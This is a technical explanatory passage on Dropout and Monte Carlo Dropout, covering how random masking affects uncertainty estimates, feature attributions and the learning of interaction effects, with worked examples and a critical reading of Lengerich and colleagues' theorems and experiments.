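# Why explanations and uncertainty estimates based on Dropout can mislead, and how to read Monte Carlo Dropout with caution

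## What are Dropout and Monte Carlo Dropout, and what are they used for?

Dropout is a technique for training artificial neural networks. On each pass through a network, it sets a random selection of the input or internal values to zero, and the network computes its output from the rest. Its inventors wanted to reduce overfitting in large networks, which can fit the accidental patterns in their training data so closely that they do badly on new data. Researchers have since also used Dropout to judge which inputs matter to a trained network and, under the name Monte Carlo Dropout, to estimate how uncertain a network's prediction is.

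A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of input features, such as the pixels of an image or a patient's age and blood pressure, and passes them through one or more layers of hidden units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to it. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, to bring the outputs closer to the known answers.

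### Random removal during training

Hinton and colleagues introduced Dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). They were concerned that a large network trained on a small training set could develop "complex co-adaptations", in which a feature detector (a hidden unit that responds to some pattern) is helpful only in combination with several other specific detectors. To prevent this, they left out a random half of the feature detectors on each training case. A detector then can't rely on specific others being present, so it has to be useful in many different contexts.

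Two years later, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) described the method in full in *Dropout*. By way of comparison, they suggested that ten conspiracies of five people each are probably a better way to create havoc than one conspiracy of fifty in which everybody has to play their part correctly. To look for the effect directly, they trained two identical networks with 256 hidden units to reconstruct images of handwritten digits, one with Dropout and one without. Both reconstructed new images about equally well. Without Dropout, individual units did not seem to detect anything meaningful on their own, while with Dropout they seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots. These differences were judged by eye, but they fit the original aim.

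The mechanics are simple. For each training case the computer draws a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each unit that Dropout may remove. An entry is zero with probability p, the Dropout rate, and one with probability 1-p, the keep rate. Each entry is independent of the others. The computer multiplies every unit's value by its entry, calculates the output and the weight changes from the units that survive, and draws a fresh mask for the next case. (Srivastava and colleagues write p for the probability of keeping a unit. Here p is always the probability of dropping one.)

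With n units there are 2ⁿ possible masks, and each one gives a different "thinned" network. Ten units give 1,024 of them. All the thinned networks share the same weights, so training with Dropout amounts to training a very large collection of networks, most of which are never sampled.

*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) distinguishes Input Dropout, which removes input features, from Activation Dropout, which removes the values of hidden units. The distinction matters for interpreting the results because an input feature, such as a blood pressure reading, usually has a meaning outside the network, while a hidden unit may already mix dozens of inputs. Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to drop 20% of the inputs and 50% of the hidden units.

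Randomly removing units lowers the average value that the next layer receives, so Dropout needs a correction. Take a hidden unit with the value 6 and a Dropout rate of 0.5. During training, the next layer receives 6 half the time and 0 the other half, so 3 on average. If Dropout is then off at prediction time, the next layer receives 6 every time, twice the average its weights have adapted to. Srivastava and colleagues corrected for this at prediction time by multiplying the unit's outgoing weights by 1-p, where p is the Dropout rate. The usual method today instead divides each surviving value by 1-p during training, so the unit in the example delivers either 12 or 0, and 6 on average. *Dropout* in PyTorch, a popular software library, uses this method with a default rate of 0.5.

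A mask with this correction built in is called a scaled mask. Each entry is 0 with probability p and 1/(1-p) otherwise, so its average is 1 and its variance is p/(1-p). The variance is 0.25 at a rate of 0.2, 1 at a rate of 0.5 and about 2.3 at a rate of 0.7, so higher rates add much more noise. The correction restores the average of each individual unit, but it does not necessarily preserve quantities that depend on several units at once.

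Dropout is switched off at prediction time because there are far too many thinned networks to run them all and average their predictions. The full network, with its weights suitably scaled, approximates that average in a single pass. Srivastava and colleagues tested the approximation on images of digits by sampling thinned networks at random for each test image and averaging their predictions. It took about 50 sampled networks to match the error rate of the full network, and larger samples did only slightly better, well within the noise of the measurement. For someone who cares only about accuracy, switching Dropout off is therefore the better choice.

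### Leaving Dropout on

The predictions of a sample of thinned networks can be averaged, but they also differ from one another, more on some inputs than on others. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed using this variation to measure uncertainty, and justified this by interpreting Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. The method is called Monte Carlo Dropout because "Monte Carlo" is the general name for estimating a quantity by repeated random sampling.

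The procedure starts from a network that somebody has already trained with Dropout. The weights stay fixed. The user feeds in one input T times, with Dropout on and a new mask each time, and records the outputs y₁ to y_T. Their mean serves as the prediction:

mean = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_T) / T

The variance of the outputs around that mean serves as the measure of uncertainty:

variance = [(y₁ − mean)² + … + (y_T − mean)²] / (T − 1)

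Pim and Pryer (2026) use this form in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*. Gal and Ghahramani divide by T, which makes little difference when T is large.

Suppose a network predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and five passes with Dropout on give 8, 11, 10, 14 and 7 days for one patient. The mean is 50/5 = 10 days. The deviations are −2, 1, 0, 4 and −3, and their squares add up to 30. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.7 days. The user would report a predicted stay of 10 days, give or take 2.7. With Dropout off, the same network would have produced a single number with no estimate of its uncertainty.

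For predictions of a quantity, Gal and Ghahramani add a second term to the variance to allow for noise in the outcomes. If that term were 4 in the hospital example, the total variance would be 11.5 and the standard deviation about 3.4 days. Their derivation calculates the noise term separately from the passes, as 2Nλ / [(1-p)l²], where N is the number of training cases, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights and l expresses an assumption about how quickly the true function varies. The user picks or tunes several of these values, so part of the reported uncertainty depends directly on those choices.

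A larger T, meaning more passes, makes the estimated mean more precise. Pim and Pryer give the error variance of that mean as the variance across masks divided by T. If the variance across masks is 7.5 for the hospital patient, five passes leave a standard error of about 1.2 days in the mean, and 500 passes reduce it to about 0.12. The spread across masks does not shrink this way, but settles to a fixed value that depends on the weights, the input and the Dropout rate. More passes give a more precise estimate of that value, but they add no information about patients.

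For classification, the user averages each class's probability over the passes. Gal and Ghahramani argue that the probabilities from a single pass are a poor guide to confidence, since a network can put nearly all the probability on one class even for an input far from its training data. Averaging over masks should make such predictions less confident if the thinned networks disagree on those inputs.

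Much of Monte Carlo Dropout's appeal is that it needs no change to the network and no retraining. However, it requires repeated forward passes, which Pim and Pryer describe as a real bottleneck for large models or models that have to answer quickly.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

One kind of uncertainty in a prediction, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited data or knowledge. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016) gives the example of a website that identifies dog breeds from photographs. If a user uploads a picture of a cat, the network has learned nothing relevant, and its output should ideally reflect this. Epistemic uncertainty includes doubt about which weights best explain the data and whether the model has the right structure. More data can reduce it.

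Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. Two patients with identical records may stay in hospital for different lengths of time, and collecting more records of the same kind would not change that. Some writers call epistemic uncertainty "reducible" and aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible". Gal avoids these labels because better measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too. For example, a blood test that the hospital did not previously record might explain why the two patients differed. Monte Carlo Dropout uses the spread of predictions across masks as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and the added noise term represents aleatoric uncertainty.

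An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its predicted frequencies match the observed ones. If a hospital predicts 90% intervals for how long 1,000 patients will stay, about 900 of the stays should fall inside their intervals. An uncalibrated estimate can still be useful, because it may correctly identify the riskier predictions even if it consistently gets the size of the risk wrong.

### What people use it for

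The best-known use, estimating predictive uncertainty, remains current. In *Automated HER2 scoring with uncertainty quantification using lensfree holography and deep learning*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Monte Carlo Dropout to breast cancer diagnosis. HER2 is a protein whose level in tumour tissue helps doctors choose a therapy, and pathologists grade it as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. The team's networks graded 412 tissue samples from patients whose data were not used in training. The team ran 256 passes per sample at a Dropout rate of 70%, combined the confidence and consistency of the results into one score, and discarded samples that scored below thresholds chosen on separate validation data.

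Accuracy rose from 80.8% on all the samples to 84.9% on those that remained after filtering. The filter removed 30.4% of the wrong gradings and 7.2% of the correct ones. Because correct gradings were much more common, each of these percentages amounts to about 24 samples, so roughly half of the discarded gradings were correct. This is still much better than chance, since discarding samples at random would have removed about four correct gradings for every wrong one. However, the filter missed about 55 wrong gradings. For this use, the uncertainty score only has to be lower, on the whole, for wrong gradings than for correct ones, and it does not have to be calibrated.

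Pim and Pryer work in scientific computing, where neural networks increasingly replace slow simulations of physical systems. They reduce the computation needed to estimate the mean and variance across masks by reusing masks across estimates of different precision. Their method does not settle whether those are the right quantities to compute, and they acknowledge that the resulting uncertainties can be miscalibrated.

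A second use of Dropout is ranking features. Feature attribution methods score each input feature by how much it contributed to a prediction or to a model's accuracy. Dropout can produce such scores by switching features off at random over many passes and comparing the passes with a given feature to the passes without it. Features whose absence does the most damage get high scores.

The third use is to put error bars on explanations. An attribution method normally returns one score for each feature. If Dropout stays on while the method runs, the scores vary slightly from mask to mask, and an analyst can read their spread as a sign of how far to trust the explanation, much as with the five hospital predictions.

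### Effects that need more than one input

All of these uses treat a network's response to random removal as evidence about what it has learned. But some of what a network learns depends on several inputs together.

An interaction is a part of a function that depends on several variables jointly and can't be written as a sum of effects of fewer variables. The number of variables is its order. For example, if drugs A and B are each harmless alone but cause 10 units of harm when taken together, that harm is an interaction of order 2. If drugs C and D each cause 5 units of harm whatever else the patient takes, they also cause 10 units together, but they don't interact, because the total is the sum of their separate effects.

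Lengerich and colleagues point out that interaction differs from correlation. Doctors may often prescribe drugs C and D together, which makes the two correlated in the data but doesn't give them a joint effect. Drugs A and B interact even if hardly anyone takes both.

Attribution is easy for C and D, which deserve 5 units each. The right answer for A and B is much less clear. Removing either drug from a patient who takes both eliminates all of the harm, but giving either drug to a patient who takes neither causes no harm. A method based on removing drugs and a method based on adding them will therefore give opposite results for drug A, although both are factually correct.

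Random masks do some of each, since they sometimes remove one drug, sometimes the other and sometimes both. Dropout's original purpose is also a reason for suspicion, because most of the complex co-adaptations it was meant to discourage are, as Lengerich and colleagues observe, interaction effects. Dropout is now used to measure networks that may contain these effects. Lengerich and colleagues therefore ask whether it treats functions equivalently, and they urge caution with explanations and uncertainty measures based on it. In the example, a network that has learned the facts about all four drugs predicts 10 units of harm for A with B and 10 for C with D when every input is present. The question is whether the two predictions still look alike once random masks remove some of the inputs.

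## Why does random removal weaken effects that need several inputs?

An effect that needs several inputs disappears as soon as Dropout removes any one of them. If each input survives with probability 1-p, independently of the others, then k inputs all survive with probability (1-p)ᵏ:

| Inputs that must all survive (k) | Dropout rate 0.1 | Dropout rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% |
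| 3 | 72.9% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 6.25% |

Without the scaling correction, drugs A and B both survive on a quarter of the passes at a Dropout rate of 0.5, so their average predicted harm falls from 10 units to 2.5. Drugs C and D each contribute 5 units on half of the passes, so their combined average falls only from 10 to 5. At a rate of 0.1, the averages are 8.1 and 9, so the gap is much smaller.

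Lengerich and colleagues base their account of Dropout on this survival argument. To turn it into a theorem, they need an exact way to divide a function into effects of different orders, and it matters which of the possible ways they choose.

### Dividing a function by order

Lengerich and colleagues use the functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance"). It writes a function as a constant, plus one component for each single variable, plus one for each pair, and so on:

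F(X) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …

Many different sets of components would add up to the same F. The functional ANOVA picks one set by imposing a condition on every component f_u, where u is the group of variables it depends on. The product of f_u and any function of a smaller group drawn from u must average to zero over the data. A smaller group therefore cannot help predict f_u. A pure interaction effect is then defined as variance that a group of variables explains and no smaller group can.

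Because the definition averages over the data, the division between single-variable effects and interactions depends on how the data are distributed. Lengerich and colleagues point out that a product X₁X₂, the textbook example of an interaction, is a pure interaction only if the two variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Otherwise, the single variables can explain part of it.

The drugs show how large that part can be. Let A and B equal 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 for the rest, and suppose that half of the patients take each drug, independently. The harm is 10AB, and a short calculation gives its components:

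10AB = 2.5 + 5(A − ½) + 5(B − ½) + 10(A − ½)(B − ½)

The variance of the harm is 18.75, of which A alone explains 6.25, B alone 6.25 and the pure interaction 6.25. Two thirds of the variance therefore counts as effects of single drugs, although neither drug causes harm on its own. This is correct because, among these patients, learning that someone takes drug A raises the expected harm from 2.5 to 5. But that increase depends on which drugs the patients take as well as on what the drugs do.

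### The theorem and its remainder

Theorem 1 of Lengerich and colleagues concerns Input Dropout with unscaled masks. It gives the average output over all masks M for a fixed input X:

average of F(X with mask M) = Σ [ (1-p)^|u| · f_u(X) + a_u(X) ]

The sum runs over all groups of variables u, and |u| is the number of variables in the group. Each component shrinks by the survival probability of its variables. The remainder a_u collects what the component contributes on passes where at least one of its variables is missing. (The preprint prints the probabilities in the remainder the wrong way round. Each missing variable should contribute a factor of p and each surviving variable a factor of 1-p.)

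Corollary 1.1 covers the case where the remainder disappears. If a component is a product of functions of single variables, and each function is zero when its variable is zero, then removing any variable makes the whole component zero. The component's average then shrinks to exactly (1-p)ᵏ of its original value. Lengerich and colleagues plot this for products of one to four variables. The text of their 2021 preprint mistakenly gives the average for four variables at a rate of 0.5 as 12.5% of its original value, which is the figure for three variables. Their formula gives 6.25% for four, and the theorem is unaffected.

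The argument is less secure when the remainder does not disappear. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the remainder averages to zero over the data, because of the condition that defines the components. If the inputs are independent, this is true for masks that remove only some of a component's variables, but not for the mask that removes all of them, because the component then has the fixed value f_u(0, …, 0). The remainder therefore averages p^|u| · f_u(0, …, 0), which is zero only if the effect is zero when all its inputs are zero.

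In the drug example, the remainder doesn't vanish. The pure interaction 10(A − ½)(B − ½) equals 2.5 for a patient who takes neither drug, so at a dropout rate of 0.5 the remainder averages 0.625 across patients. For a patient who takes both drugs, the theorem's main term is 0.625, a quarter of 2.5, but the remainder is −0.625. The interaction therefore averages zero across masks for this patient, rather than the 0.625 that (1-p)ᵏ alone would suggest. The whole prediction still averages 2.5, because masking doesn't change the constant in the decomposition.

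### An exact version

There is another way to divide a function, and with it the factor (1-p)ᵏ holds for any function and any input, with no remainder. It starts from the output when every input is zero. For each single input, it then records how much the output changes when only that input is present. For each pair, it records the further change that the two single inputs do not account for, and it continues in this way up to the full set. In symbols, the term for a set of inputs T is

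t(T) = output with only T present − sum of t(S) over all smaller sets S inside T

These are the zero-baseline terms. Drugs A and B have a single term, of size 2 and worth 10. Drugs C and D have two terms, each of size 1 and worth 5. These terms match what most people would say about the drugs, and they don't depend on how many patients take the drugs.

On any one pass, the output is the sum of the terms whose inputs have all survived. A term of size k is present with probability (1-p)ᵏ, so

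average output = Σ (1-p)^|T| · t(T)

The proof assumes nothing about the training, the data or the architecture. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove the same identity in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, while studying whether a prediction changes when features are added to an explanation. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an older counterpart from game theory, Guillermo Owen's "multilinear extension", which gives the expected value of a coalition when each player joins independently with a given probability. Setting every probability to 1-p gives the average output under Dropout.

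Jin and colleagues also calculate how random masking changes the Fourier expansion, a standard way of splitting up functions of on/off inputs. When each input is on half the time, independently, this expansion is the same as the functional ANOVA. Masking moves weight from each term to terms with fewer inputs. At a rate of 0.5, a pure pair effect keeps a quarter of its weight, a quarter moves to each of its two inputs, and the last quarter moves to the constant. This shift produces the remainder in Theorem 1. The quarter that moves to the constant is the 0.625 in the drug example.

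A drawback of the exact version is that its terms depend on what zero stands for. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes a "baseline" functional ANOVA, in which the data matter only through the choice of baseline, from a "conditional" one, which fully accounts for the distribution of the features. The zero-baseline terms are of the first kind.

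For the drugs, zero is a sensible baseline because it means that the patient doesn't take the drug. The result changes if the hospital's database instead has a column N for "does not take A", so that N = 1 − A. The harm is then 10B − 10NB. For a patient who takes both drugs, N is already 0, so the whole prediction comes from the single-input term 10B. At a rate of 0.5, it averages 5, compared with 2.5 under the original coding. The patient and the facts about the drugs are the same, but removing N now treats the patient as taking drug A.

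### Joint effects that hold up better

The identity shows that random removal does not always weaken the combined effect of interacting inputs as much as the effect of a single input, because zero-baseline terms can be negative. Suppose that two other drugs, E and F, cause 10 units of harm whether a patient takes either one or both. The harm is 10E + 10F − 10EF, which contains an interaction of order 2. At a rate of 0.5, the average for a patient on both drugs is 5 + 5 − 2.5 = 7.5. This is 75% of the original prediction, compared with 50% for an effect of a single input.

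The interaction term has shrunk to a quarter, as expected, but because it was reducing the total, its shrinking keeps the total from falling as far. Random removal weakens an effect most when it needs all of several inputs and least when any one of them can produce it, though both kinds of effect count as interactions.

The same difficulty arises in a separate argument by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*. They measure the interaction between two variables by how much masking one changes the other's Shapley value, a measure of credit based on a game-theory rule for sharing a reward among players. They split this interaction into contributions from patterns, each of which requires certain further variables to be present. If dropout keeps 5 of 10 further variables, 50% of the patterns that need one of them remain possible, compared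 with 22% of those that need two and 8% of those that need three.

Dropout therefore weakens larger patterns more, as in the survival argument. To conclude that the interaction as a whole gets weaker, Zhang and colleagues have to assume that most of the contributions have the same sign. Without that assumption, the conclusion can fail. For example, if one contribution is +5 and another is −4, the total is 1. Halving the first and cutting the second to a tenth raises the total to 2.1.

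### What scaling restores

All the results so far use unscaled masks, but most software divides the values it keeps by 1-p. The entries of a scaled mask are independent and average 1, so the product of several entries also averages 1. At a rate of 0.5, drugs A and B are both kept on a quarter of the passes, but each then has the value 2, so the network's prediction of 10AB becomes 40. The average is 10, as it was without Dropout, and the average for C and D is also 10.

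By this calculation, the gap between 2.5 and 5 disappears. The variance now depends on the order of the effect, because the prediction for A and B is either 0 or 40, while the prediction for C and D is 0, 10 or 20.

Scaling restores the average of a product only because a product keeps growing when its inputs grow, which many functions don't do. Suppose the network instead predicts 10 units of harm whenever A and B are both above one half. Its predictions match 10AB for every real patient. But when a mask keeps both inputs and scales them to 2, it still predicts 10. This happens in a quarter of the masks, so the average prediction is 2.5.

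The identity still holds with scaled masks if the terms are calculated at the enlarged input, where every value is divided by 1-p. The factor (1-p)ᵏ cancels only for terms that grow in proportion to each of their inputs. Class probabilities can't exceed 1, so if a classifier is confident only when four features are all present, scaling can't make up for the passes where removing a feature sharply lowers its confidence.

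Whether Input Dropout lowers the average of a joint effect therefore depends on k, p, the software's convention and the shape of the function. Two networks that give the same output for every patient in the hospital can give different outputs when inputs are masked.

### From masked outputs to biased learning

The shrinkage described so far comes from evaluating a fixed function with masks on. It would occur even in a network trained without Dropout, and it disappears once the masks are off. Lengerich and colleagues also claim that Dropout biases what a network learns, a bias that would remain with Dropout off.

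In Corollary 1.2, Lengerich and colleagues apply Theorem 1 to the gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on a training case. The gradient depends on the inputs, so the functional ANOVA can divide it by order too. The part that depends on k inputs is multiplied by (1-p)ᵏ on average, apart from a remainder with the same weakness as before. They interpret this factor as giving each order its own learning rate, the number that sets how far the weights move at each step. With a nominal learning rate of 0.01 and a Dropout rate of 0.5, the part that needs one input would have a learning rate of 0.005, and the part that needs four would have a rate of 0.000625.

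They also measured gradients in networks at the very start of training. Even heavy Dropout made the gradients only slightly smaller when the network was fitting an effect of order 1, but much smaller when the effect was of order 4.

In the learning-rate interpretation, k counts the inputs that a part of the gradient depends on, which is not always the order of the effect the network is learning. For example, if a network predicts w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, which has no interaction, and training minimises the squared error, the gradient for w₁ still contains the product X₁X₂. This is because the error depends on both inputs and the gradient multiplies the error by X₁.

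Lengerich and colleagues also say that networks trained with Input Dropout converge to different solutions, and that neither more training nor more data removes the bias. A lower learning rate alone would not normally explain this, because longer training would then reach the same solution. A very small model shows how Input Dropout can both lower the learning rate and change the solution.

Suppose the outcome is 10 times the product of k inputs, and the network has a single weight w that multiplies this product. Training minimises the squared error. The calculation below applies only to this model.

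- With unscaled masks, the average gradient is (1-p)ᵏ times its usual size for every value of w. Training is slower, but w still ends at 10. At prediction time, however, the correction used by Srivastava and colleagues multiplies each input by 1-p, so the predicted effect is 10(1-p)ᵏ times the product of the inputs.
- With scaled masks, w itself ends at 10(1-p)ᵏ. The surviving passes produce very large values, and the squared error punishes a large weight heavily on those passes.

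Both conventions lead to the same final prediction. With a rate of 0.5, unlimited data and Dropout off, the predicted effect is half the correct size when it needs one input and a quarter when it needs two. This supports the claim that Input Dropout gives biased estimates, and that the bias grows with the number of inputs an effect needs. But a full network has many more weights, and correlated inputs can partly replace one another, so experiments are needed to measure the bias in practice.

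In the scaled version of this model, training with Dropout already makes the average prediction too small. Leaving Dropout on at prediction time adds spread but does not lower the average further. Monte Carlo Dropout has both problems because it uses masks in training and again in evaluation. Switching Dropout off after training leaves only the training bias, while masking the inputs of a network trained without Dropout produces only the effect of masking at evaluation.

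Training can also change how masking affects a network later. Jin and colleagues masked random parts of images and text and averaged the predictions. Accuracy fell more gradually for transformers, a widely used type of network, than for the older image networks they tested. They think this is likely because transformer training involves random masking. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, find that Dropout has two distinct but entangled effects during training. The explicit effect comes from the change to the average training objective, and the implicit effect comes from the randomness of the updates. A learning rate for each order does not fully describe either effect.

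### Do the growing numbers cancel out?

With N inputs, the number of possible interactions of order k is "N choose k", which at first rises steeply as k grows, while the survival probability (1-p)ᵏ falls steeply. Lengerich and colleagues attach some importance to this symmetry, and the abstract of their 2022 AISTATS paper repeats the preprint's claim that these rates "effectively cancel".

They illustrate the balance with 25 inputs, which allow 25 possible effects of order 1 and 300 of order 2. At a Dropout rate of 0.5, multiplying these counts by the survival probabilities gives 12.5 and 75. The product rises to 287.5 at order 3 and about 791 at order 4, peaks at about 4,225 at order 8, and then falls. The Dropout rate would have to be at least 11/12, or about 92%, for the product not to rise from order 1 to order 2.

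So the rates do not cancel at ordinary settings, but Dropout does reduce the imbalance. Without it, the number of possible interactions peaks at orders 12 and 13, with about 5.2 million at each. Weighting each interaction by its probability of surviving Dropout reduces the total over all orders from about 33.5 million to about 25,000. The reduction falls mostly on the high orders, but order 8 still has far more weight than order 1. The number of possible interactions is also a poor guide to how many a network will learn, since that depends on the data and the architecture. The claim that Dropout disfavours any particular high-order product does not depend on the rates cancelling.

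### Hidden units count differently

Corollary 1.3 extends the gradient argument to Activation Dropout. The factor is again (1-p)ᵏ, but k is now the number of hidden units in the layer that act together, regardless of how many input features those units depend on.

Suppose a hidden unit computes A + B − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. It equals 1 for a patient who takes both drugs and 0 for everybody else, so it already represents the interaction. The network multiplies it by 10 to predict the harm. If unscaled Activation Dropout removes this unit half the time, the prediction averages 5, compared with 2.5 under Input Dropout. The prediction falls by half, as it would for an effect of one input, because the harm from A and B is an effect of order 1 for Activation Dropout in this layer.

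Dropout is sometimes applied only just before the last layer, which usually computes a weighted sum in a network that predicts a quantity. Every effect is then of order 1 in the units that Dropout can remove. On average, unscaled masks multiply every effect by 1-p (apart from any constant that the last layer adds), and scaled masks preserve every effect exactly, including interactions among dozens of inputs.

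Dropout can also weaken the effect of a single input as much as that of a product of three inputs. This happens if Dropout acts on three successive hidden layers and the input's effect passes through only one unit in each. The effect then gets through only when all three units are kept, which happens on 12.5% of passes at a rate of 0.5. Large networks usually have parallel routes, which reduce this weakening.

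Lengerich and colleagues use this distinction to explain the common advice to set higher Dropout rates in deeper layers. Early layers may need to combine pixels or words into meaningful patterns, and heavy Dropout there would interfere with this. Deeper layers can then mostly add up evidence from several sources, which Dropout disturbs less. On this account, Activation Dropout disturbs an interaction among input features least if the network forms it before the first layer where Dropout acts.

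## Do networks trained with Dropout really learn fewer interactions?

In the one-weight model, training with Input Dropout left a two-input effect at a quarter of its correct size, even when the trained model was run without masks. Testing whether full networks behave similarly requires a way to measure how much of a trained network's output depends on single inputs, how much on pairs, and so on.

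### Measuring the interactions in a network

Lengerich and colleagues use distillation, which means training a simpler model, in their case a set of boosted decision trees, to copy a network's outputs. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, and boosting adds up many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

The depth of the trees limits the order of the effects they can represent. A tree of depth 1 tests one input, such as whether a patient takes drug A, so a sum of such trees is a sum of single-input effects. A tree of depth 2 can test for drug A and then for drug B. Lengerich and colleagues fit trees of depth 1 to the network, then trees of depth 2 to what the first set missed, and continue with deeper trees. The variance that each stage adds is the measured size of the effects of that order. For the harm from drugs A and B, a perfect measurement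 would match the functional ANOVA, with two thirds of the variance at order 1 and one third at order 2.

To check the method, the team trained networks on products of one, two or three features out of five, with every feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. These products are pure interactions, so all the variance should appear at a single order. With only 100 samples for the distillation, the shallow trees fitted badly and left too much variance for the deeper ones, which exaggerated the high orders. The measurement became more accurate with 1,000 and then 10,000 samples, and it never exaggerated the low orders.

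That is reassuring, but the main experiments have 25 features, which makes the networks harder to copy. The copying error may also depend on Dropout. If Dropout makes a network's function smoother, shallow trees can copy it more easily, and some of the apparent shift towards low-order interactions could come from the measurement.

### Networks trained on noise

The clearest result comes from an experiment on pure noise. Lengerich and colleagues generated 1,500 samples with 25 random features and an outcome drawn independently of them, so any effect a network finds is spurious. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units at various Dropout rates and repeated the experiment 10 times.

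Both Input Dropout and Activation Dropout reduced the total size of the spurious effects. The share of the variance at low orders also rose steadily with the Dropout rate, so Dropout did not shrink the effects of all orders in the same proportion.

In larger networks, with 128 units in each hidden layer, Input Dropout still greatly reduced the high-order effects, but Activation Dropout had only a small impact. Lengerich and colleagues expected this, since Activation Dropout acts on combinations of hidden units and a wider layer spreads the computation over more units. Many networks in current use have far wider layers and use Dropout only on hidden units, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a strong bias against interactions among input features in those networks.

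Networks learn many high-order effects from noise, yet they are known to struggle with real ones. The standard hard case is parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of inputs are switched on. Lengerich and colleagues explain that there are so many possible interactions that a flexible network is likely to find one that fits the training data, but unlikely to find the correct one. With 25 features, there are 2,300 possible three-way interactions, and at most a few of them will be real.

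Training a network on noise therefore shows that Dropout removes spurious interactions, but not how much of a real interaction it removes. Real interactions matter at least as much for explanations and uncertainty estimates.

### When the data contain real interactions

Two further experiments test this indirectly by comparing which Dropout rates give the most accurate networks. If Dropout suppresses interactions, the best rate should be lower when the data contain important interactions.

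For one of them, Lengerich and colleagues modified 20-NewsGroups, a collection of documents that a classifier has to sort into 20 groups. They added k random features between 0 and 1, and a 21st class that was the right answer whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. These are the average test accuracies over five runs:

| Features in the planted rule (k) | Rate 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
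|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% | 54% | 57% | 55% | 47% |
| 2 | 39% | 38% | 40% | 40% | 38% | 27% |
| 3 | 39% | 41% | 41% | 40% | 40% | 27% |

Lengerich and colleagues report best rates of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 for k = 1, 2 and 3, but the last two are each the lower of two tied rates. Taking the higher rate in each tie makes the decline less steady, at 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The standard deviations across runs are mostly 1 to 3 percentage points, so for k = 2 and k = 3 the data barely distinguish any of the rates from 0.125 to 0.5.

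Changing k changes the size of the 21st class as well as the order of the rule. The class contains about half of the documents when k is 1, a quarter when k is 2 and an eighth when k is 3. At k = 1, a classifier that always chose the 21st class would be right about half the time, which is close to the accuracies in the first row. The tasks in the three rows therefore differ considerably, and the best Dropout rate could differ for that reason.

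The planted rule isn't a pure interaction either. By the same calculation as for drugs A and B, the pure k-way part accounts for 1/(2ᵏ − 1) of the rule's variance, which is a third for k = 2 and a seventh for k = 3. The survival argument still applies to the whole rule, because the rule fails if any of the k features is set to zero.

The other experiment used records of New York City's bike-share scheme to predict demand for bicycles. Cyclists plan around hourly, daily and weekly cycles, so the effect of the hour depends on the day. The best Dropout rate was 0, and networks with high rates did worse on new data. Lengerich and colleagues argue that one would expect this result if Dropout suppresses interactions, but not if it is a general remedy for overfitting.

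However, the dataset is also large, and a general remedy for overfitting is less useful when there is plenty of data, so an optimal Dropout rate of 0 fits both explanations. Lengerich and colleagues advise lower rates for large datasets and give this one as their example.

The best Dropout rate can also depend on things other than interactions. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) studies a small network that learns a signal from noisy labels. Without Dropout, its hidden units tend to fit the same noise and so become correlated. Dropout reduces these correlations but also leaves the units less aligned with the signal, because each unit receives fewer updates. The best rate balances these two effects, and the paper examines how it varies with the amount of label noise. A low best rate is therefore weak evidence that a dataset contains interactions.

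### Weight decay and early stopping

Singling out Dropout makes sense only if other methods of limiting overfitting affect interactions differently. Lengerich and colleagues compared it with two common alternatives, weight decay and early stopping. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, and early stopping ends training before the network has fitted the data as closely as it can.

Strong weight decay modestly reduced the high-order effects in networks trained on the same kind of noise data. Matching Dropout's reduction required a penalty so strong that training became unstable, and with weight decay above 0.2, the networks learned to give the same prediction for every input.

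A constant is the right answer for data that are pure noise, though Lengerich and colleagues count learning one against weight decay. The comparison does suggest that weight decay is less selective than Dropout, because high-order interactions did not shrink much faster than low-order ones. To show that Dropout is the better choice in practice, they would need data with a real signal, where learning a constant would make predictions worse.

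For early stopping, they did use data with a signal. They again generated 1,500 samples of 25 features between −1 and 1, and tracked the effects that the networks had learned at each stage of training. There were three versions of the outcome, all with added noise:

- sin(X₀) + cos(X₁), meant to contain only single-input effects
- sin(X₀)cos(X₁), meant to contain only a pair effect
- sin(X₀)cos(X₁)X₂, meant to contain only a three-way effect

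They report that networks with little or no Dropout overfitted badly by relying on high-order interactions, and that different Dropout rates led to different final solutions. Networks tended to learn simple functions early at every Dropout rate, and Dropout delayed the high-order effects further. Early stopping combined with Dropout therefore left fewer interactions, although early stopping alone did not specifically target them.

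By the definition that Lengerich and colleagues adopt, the second and third outcomes do not match their descriptions, because each factor in such a product would have to average zero. Between −1 and 1 the sine does average zero, but the cosine stays between 0.54 and 1 and averages sin(1), or about 0.84. The pair effect therefore splits into two parts:

sin(X₀)cos(X₁) = 0.84 sin(X₀) + sin(X₀)(cos(X₁) − 0.84)

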